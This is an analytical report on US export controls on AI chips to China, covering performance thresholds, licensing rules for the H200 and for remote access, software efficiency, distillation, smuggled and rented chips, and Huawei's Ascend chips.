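In December 2024, the Bureau restricted memory for the first time. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes this rule and others in the same series. The rule covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips beside an AI processor, if a stack delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Every stack in production at the time exceeded this limit. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers 670 GB/s, or roughly 6 GB/s per square millimetre.

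This control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not affect the H20, because it excludes memory already packaged with a processor. Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with Chinese designs made in foreign factories. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless specific evidence shows otherwise. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

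In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. According to the company's filing that month, the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Earlier thresholds for finished processors had not included memory bandwidth. Three months later, the administration assured NVIDIA that it could resume shipments, according to Becher (2025) in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

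### Which chip suits which work

The table shows how the 2022 and 2023 rules shaped the chips differently. Compute figures are for 16-bit numbers, NVLink speeds are totals for both directions, and machine balance is compute divided by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Compute (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink | Machine balance (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 295 |
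| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 37 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 206 |

The large matrix products in training do thousands of FLOP per byte, well above the machine balance of all four chips, so by the roofline rule arithmetic limits their speed. The H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the others to compute them. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3 in the same time. The H20's links would not have been the problem, because the chip computes so slowly that even InfiniBand would be just fast enough to hide the expert traffic of DeepSeek-V4-Pro behind computation.

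Serving is less clear-cut. The next table extends the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit parameters on eight GPUs. Its figures are upper limits because they leave out communication and the arithmetic in attention. In the last two rows, the batch is as large as memory allows.

| Task | H100 or H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 5,000 tokens | 0.26 s | 1.71 s | 0.26 s |
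| Writing for one user, tokens/s | 66 | 79 | 95 |
| Writing for many users, 5,000 tokens each, tokens/s | 3,800 | 2,900 | 9,500 |
| Writing for many users, 50,000 tokens each, tokens/s | 380 | 580 | 950 |

Reading prompts is much like training, so the H20 does it badly. When generating text for a single user, only memory bandwidth matters, and the H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100. The H20 falls behind again when serving many short conversations, because a batch of about 37 tokens fully occupies its arithmetic units. Only about 14 long conversations fit in the memory of eight H20s, too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. Eight H100s fit only nine and take about as long per step, so the H20s generate text 1.5 times as fast across all conversations.

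The H20 is therefore good for long texts and for fast answers to a few users, but mediocre for cheap, high-volume chat. Its advantage shrinks for models with a smaller cache, such as DeepSeek-V3, because more conversations fit in memory and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck sooner.

The H200 is at least as good as the H100 at everything. It trains at about the same speed and, in the two examples where memory is full, generates 2.5 times as much text because its memory is faster and has room for three times as many conversations.

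### January 2026: licences for the H200

The H200 is also the chip that the United States decided to let China buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, the Bureau considers each licence application on its merits if the chip has

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

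The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The thresholds seem to be based on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. NVIDIA's GB200 chips exceed both thresholds, with a TPP of 40,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The rule requires exporters to report a chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity but limits neither, although the 2022 rule relied on link bandwidth.

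Most of the conditions concern the supply and use of the chips:

- The product was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports to China will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them.
- The TPP exported to China and Macau adds up to no more than half the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military or intelligence use, and the buyer screens anyone who uses them remotely.
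- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users missing from the application, unless the Bureau agrees.
- An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The second condition limits a chip's shipments to China to half its US shipments. On a literal reading, a chip like the H800, which NVIDIA sold only in China and nearby markets, could never qualify. Chipmakers now have a reason to offer China the same products as their US customers, instead of the special versions with one property cut that they previously had reason to make.

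The more lenient policy also applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel through the United States for testing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that they are subject to a tariff there, which the government introduced alongside the policy with the same performance thresholds. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives the rate as 25%.

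AsiaOne reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, NVIDIA said it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, nearly 300 times the number of GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3. Chinese government policy currently restricts sales of these chips more than US export rules do.

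### Chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country, either by having a subsidiary buy them or by renting them. The law treated these two cases differently until last month.

Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered any company, including a subsidiary, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. Some exporters may have thought this requirement had lapsed, because the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a later rule that had incorporated it. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement still applied. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

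A Chinese company could legally train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, for example, even if it could not have imported those chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this route. The Bureau filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An operator that starts providing such access later also needs a licence.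 Operators already providing it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

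"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 300 GB200 chips. DeepSeek-V3's training cluster was 2.7 times as large. But at DeepSeek's speed, 760 GPUs could do the same training in about five months, so the threshold mainly slows the training of such a model rather than preventing it. Serving reaches the limit sooner, because a company can't make its users wait for months. DeepSeek's service used about 1,800 GPUs in February 2025.

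The threshold is based only on arithmetic performance, so it is a poor measure of capacity for text generation. About 5,100 H20s have the same total TPP as 760 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth. Under the 2023 thresholds, the H20 falls outside the category of processors that the data-centre rule covers.

These rules may change again soon. The Bureau is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) describes a growing dispute over the policy. NVIDIA's chief executive testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

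### What software can make up for

The limit on link speed between chips is the easiest restriction to work around, as DeepSeek did on the H800. Software can also partly compensate for low memory bandwidth, through lower precision, smaller caches and larger batches. But a developer has to design and train the model for a smaller cache, and the chip must still read the active parameters at every step, which limits how fast it can generate text for one user.

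Software can compensate much less for a limit on arithmetic speed. Raising utilisation from 40% could make an H20 at most about 2.1 times as fast, but it would have to be 6.7 times as fast to match an H100 at 40% utilisation. A method that needs fewer operations could close the remaining gap for a particular model, though it would also work on an H100.

Software cannot get around the cap on exports relative to US sales, because that cap limits the number of chips, not their design. The 12,000,000 limit may be easier to avoid. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. With a method like DiLoCo, a company could rent 700 GPUs from each of several unrelated operators and exchange parameters only occasionally over ordinary connections. It is unclear whether those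 data centres would count as linked if only their customer's software connected them.

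## Whether software efficiency undermines export controls

Software can make up for some of the restrictions on chips. Critics of the US export controls argue that the controls therefore restrict Chinese developers less each year, because better software and training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They also argue that the controls can backfire by pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient than their US competitors, since companies short of chips have the strongest reason to save compute.

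Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published a month after DeepSeek-V3 came out, suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best US and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two to three, and points out that it narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. In an essay that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic compare the 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies they visited with Toyota, which learned to build cars more cheaply than Detroit because steel and capital were scarce.

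### Access and performance

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware had become cheaper. They call one result the access effect: more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most compute can build more capable models than before.

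Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of compute and a restricted one has 10. With today's methods, ability A takes 20 units and ability B takes 250. The table gives each developer's effective compute after different changes.

| Case | Leader | Restricted developer | Ratio | Who has A | Who has B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 | 10 | Leader | Nobody |
| Both become 3 times as efficient | 300 | 30 | 10 | Both | Leader |
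| Only the restricted developer does | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | Both | Nobody |
| Both do, and the leader triples its chips | 900 | 30 | 30 | Both | Leader |

Whether software efficiency defeats export controls depends on what the controls are for. They can only delay China from gaining a given ability, not prevent it permanently. If the aim is instead to preserve a lead over China, efficiency gains that both sides share leave the ratio of their effective compute unchanged, and only gains that favour China reduce the lead.

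But an unchanged ratio doesn't mean an unchanged delay. The delay is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the restricted developer has now:

delay in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute).

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of 17 months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year on both sides, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same gap amounts to a lead of ten months. Shared progress weakens the controls in this sense, even though the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

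A lead also matters less where better models are no longer much more useful, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Some office work may be close to this ceiling. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an estimate by a co-founder of the measurement company Larridin that recent Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of US models. US models are still better on the most complex tasks.

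### Whether scarcity produces special gains

The controls would backfire only if Chinese developers gained more from efficiency than US developers do. Dario Amodei argues in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not gained more. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements that act like extra compute, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. The companies then use the savings to build better models instead of buying fewer chips.

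Amodei calculates that DeepSeek-V3 was no cheaper than one would expect. If training costs fall about fourfold a year, and V3 lagged the best US models by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute, then V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as US models from a year before. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek's, and the fourfold rate is a guess. But his conclusion also holds at the 2.7-fold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, which implies that V3 should have cost 5.4 times less. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3's final run, at $5.6 million, was also 5.4 times cheaper.

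In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies sees some merit in the claim that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, because the first version had left a large gap. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on NVIDIA's V100 from 2017. Instead, NVIDIA blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and could legally sell the modified chips for a year, during which its disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Allen rejects the claim that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. He adds that US companies already knew some of DeepSeek's methods but had not published them, so outsiders thought both the old and new ideas were Chinese inventions.

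The techniques give only limited support to the idea that scarcity produced them. DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow NVLink, but most of its communication work dealt with InfiniBand, which is just as slow on unrestricted chips. GPipe, PagedAttention and DiLoCo all came from organisations that could buy any chip they wanted. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, believes that a lack of compute led Chinese developers to more efficient forms of attention, while US companies at first just used more chips. DeepSeek-V4's small cache shows that the savings are real, but not that DeepSeek would have ignored them with more chips.

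Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the compute can reach the frontier through innovation, and concludes that innovation probably favours the companies with more compute. Small training runs make it less risky to try an unusual design. But testing ideas takes compute, some improvements help more at larger scale, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

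A company with few chips can still improve its kernels, but better utilisation would only about double its speed. To overcome a tenfold gap, it would also have to find methods that need fewer operations, and that research takes many training runs, which are harder to do with few chips.

Published gains also spread quickly. DeepSeek introduced its compressed KV cache in May 2024, and other Chinese developers were using it within about a year, according to Azhar and Petrovic. Later adopters include Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Ant Group. US companies can read the same papers, but Chinese developers can learn less from the leading US companies, which now publish little about their methods. Openness therefore helps Chinese developers as a group to keep up, but makes it hard for them to hold an advantage over US companies.

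### Four to seven times more from each chip

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as a scaling law would predict. They did not measure how efficiently Chinese or US developers train models, so the estimate does not compare the two.

Azhar and Petrovic start from computing capacity. By early 2026, the United States had almost eight times as much deployable AI compute as China, up from three times in 2023. About half of China's compute was being used to serve users, so they estimate that at the end of 2025 China had roughly as much available for training as US companies had in mid-2023. If a model's ability depended only on compute, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. DeepSeek puts the actual gap at three to six months, and CAISI, a US government testing centre, puts it at eight months.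 Azhar and Petrovic attribute the smaller gap to efficiency.

The scaling law's weak point is that it holds training efficiency constant. Algorithms improved everywhere between 2023 and 2025, so any developer who trained with 2023 compute and 2025 methods would beat the prediction. The delay formula accounts for this progress. The table again assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. It includes a 16-fold gap as an extreme case, in which China uses half its compute for training and the United States uses nearly all of its own.

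| US advantage in compute | Expected delay | Factor left to explain if the real delay is 8 months | If it is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 9 months | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 2.6 | 8.1 |

With an eightfold compute gap, Chinese developers need hardly any special efficiency if CAISI's figure for their delay is right, but a factor of 4 if DeepSeek's most favourable figure is. The result is very sensitive to the measured delay, which differs between benchmarks. Any remaining factor also includes the effects of everything else that might have helped, including distillation and chips missing from the estimate of China's capacity.

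Low prices are not good evidence of compute efficiency either. Azhar and Petrovic found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token, but prices also reflect profit margins and the size of each model. Staff are also cheaper in China, where Fortune (2026) puts a Chinese AI engineer's pay at about $57,000 a year.

### Distillation

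In September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of large-scale training on answers from US models since 2024. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. The saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the small model scored 92.8% on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97.3%. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 55.5%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Reasoning in many different settings also seems to require a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and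 this takes more compute.

Distillation requires little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 150 times the MiniMax figure. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, but the companies that own the stronger models can try to. Anthropic, which owns Claude, advocates action against distillation alongside tighter chip controls.

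A several-fold saving from distillation could account for most of the factors in the last table. Part of the apparent Chinese efficiency would then depend on compute that US companies paid for, and some of that efficiency would disappear if those companies stopped others from distilling their models.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers may also have had more compute than outsiders assumed. Allen reports that SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek and its parent company had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, though other analysts consider the total of 50,000 unsubstantiated. The H100 has never been legal to sell to China. If the total is right, the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3 were about 4% of it. Amodei uses the same figure to argue that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its US rivals, so scarcity could not have been the main reason for its innovations.

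Smuggling probably supplied some of China's chips. In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth over $100 million. At $25,000 to $60,000 per chip, a total of $800 million would buy 13,000 to 32,000 chips. Epoch AI also thinks tens of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs reached China illegally. That many would be plenty for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. Amodei doubts that smuggling can grow much more, because a country that can hide $1 billion of trade could hardly hide $100 billion.

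Renting can supply more chips than that without smuggling. According to the Wall Street Journal, about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. US rules largely permitted such arrangements until 19 November 2026.

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published by Will DePue of Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, provides the best technical evidence about which chips Chinese developers use. Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers computed from a starting number, the seed. A GPU generates these numbers in many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many multiprocessors the chip has, so the same seed can produce a different arrangement on another type of chip. A Hopper chip such as the H100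 has 132 multiprocessors, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their initial values.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the traces in each published model. With that many attempts, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The best matches for six Chinese models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the average, all with Blackwell chips. The six are two versions of DeepSeek-V4, two of Moonshot's Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and DePue reproduced two of the matches on real Blackwell chips.

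This is strong evidence that someone created the initial weights on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that the later training also used them, although there is no obvious reason to switch hardware. AMD chips in an unusual configuration could leave the same traces, and DePue has ruled this out completely only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Kimi models share a seed, so they may come from a single training run. The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so the companies may have rented them legally abroad.

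Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs and Kimi K3 on 2,000 to 3,000, for two to three months each. Anyone who assumed these GPUs were H800s would underestimate the compute by a factor of about 2.5, the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, and overestimate the developers' efficiency by the same factor.

Some strong Chinese models did not depend on Blackwell chips. Among the models DePue could analyse, the newest from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, though the method cannot distinguish a legal H800 from a smuggled H100.

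### Training on Huawei's chips

If Chinese developers could replace NVIDIA's chips with domestic ones, export controls would matter much less. Huawei's Ascend line is the main candidate. Huawei introduced the Ascend 950PR in March 2026, and Azhar and Petrovic consider it roughly equal to NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR this year.

Software has held these chips back. Allen told the House subcommittee in 2025 that a lack of compatible programs kept many purchased Ascend chips underused, and that moving all of DeepSeek's work from NVIDIA's programming system to Huawei's would probably take years. (Underuse in this sense includes chips that stand idle, so it isn't the same as low model FLOP utilisation.)

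Well-tuned software can run Ascend chips fairly efficiently. Huawei's 384-chip system served DeepSeek-R1 at high speed in 2025. Post-training on Ascend chips has reportedly reached a model FLOP utilisation of 34.22%, compared with 38.9% for DeepSeek-V3's training on H800s, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting operations.

Pretraining is more demanding than post-training because it usually takes far more compute and requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks or months. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took over 500 times as many GPU-hours as its post-training, although post-training has grown since. One faulty chip can halt a job of that size, as Meta found with Llama 3. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that Ascend chips tended to have many defects and that the supply was divided among many developers, so few of them could assemble a very large cluster. It judged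 large-scale training on these chips to be much more difficult, but not impossible.

At least one company appears to have trained a model without NVIDIA chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of "AI ASICs", chips built specifically for AI, and DePue found no trace of NVIDIA hardware in the published weights. It is hard to say how common this is. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and, for more than 40% of them, found no public indication of which chips were used in training.

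The number of chips Huawei can make is a bigger obstacle than how well they are utilised. The Council on Foreign Relations assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would amount to only 4% of NVIDIA's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If better software doubled the utilisation of every Huawei chip and NVIDIA's customers made no progress, the 2026 figure would effectively rise to 8%.

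Allen was less sure that Huawei would stay so far behind. According to the 2025 testimony, Huawei's chip manufacturer, SMIC, expected to have capacity for 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year. That would be enough for millions of Ascend 910C chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, but Huawei also needs the capacity for phones and other products.

### One model, many experiments and millions of users

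Efficiency weakens the controls most when a company wants to train a single model. A few thousand good chips are enough to produce a strong model, and Chinese developers can obtain that many by renting chips, smuggling them or buying older types. Each improvement in utilisation or training methods lowers the number needed.

Experiments need more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research compute at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai. If Chinese developers could copy finished methods from abroad, they should need fewer experiments, but the evidence is mixed because MiniMax spent a comparatively large share on final runs and Z.ai did not. Every Chinese developer that Azhar and Petrovic visited complained of too little compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. US researchers also complain of too little compute,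 though they have far more.

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute for the same result. Allen attributes this to their using H800s instead of H100s, but that is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V3, which trained slightly faster per chip on H800s than it did when NVIDIA's engineers ran it on H100s.

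Brookings attributes Chinese start-ups' shortage of compute to both the controls and limited capital. According to Azhar and Petrovic, Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States. Without the controls, the gap in compute would be smaller, but probably still large.

Signs of scarcity have become more concrete in recent weeks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The November rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major models, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

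Only the delay to GLM-5.5 has happened so far, and the companies expect the rest. The new rule had been in force for a week when the report appeared, so it can't have caused the missed date. Z.ai's response also fits the backfire argument. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three to four times its size because of a new design.

This seems to weaken Asia Society's point about timing. A control on new purchases takes effect slowly, because developers keep the chips they already have and can rent others abroad. The gap also narrowed during an unusual period, in late 2024, when reasoning models were new. As Amodei pointed out at the time, even a small amount of reinforcement learning brought large gains, so several companies could catch up cheaply for a while. Allen adds that China made rapid progress in solar cells and electric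 cars without any US export controls, so progress under controls does not show that the controls caused it.

Every additional user needs more chips, so demand for serving has no natural end point. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, compared with about 4,000 trillion a month for the main Western providers. The translation's editors note that China's official figure is much lower, at 140 trillion tokens a day in March, or about 4,300 trillion for the month. Even on the official figure, China was handling about as many tokens as the West with an eighth of the compute, half of which was reserved for serving. Smaller models and better serving software must both have helped, but the totals can't show how much each contributed.

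The chip shortage could limit how widely people use AI in China even if Chinese models remain good. In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the lack of GPUs the most severe problem and said that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Smaller caches and larger batches let each chip serve more people, but they also lower prices, which encourages people to run agents that use many more tokens. Demand for chips may therefore not fall.
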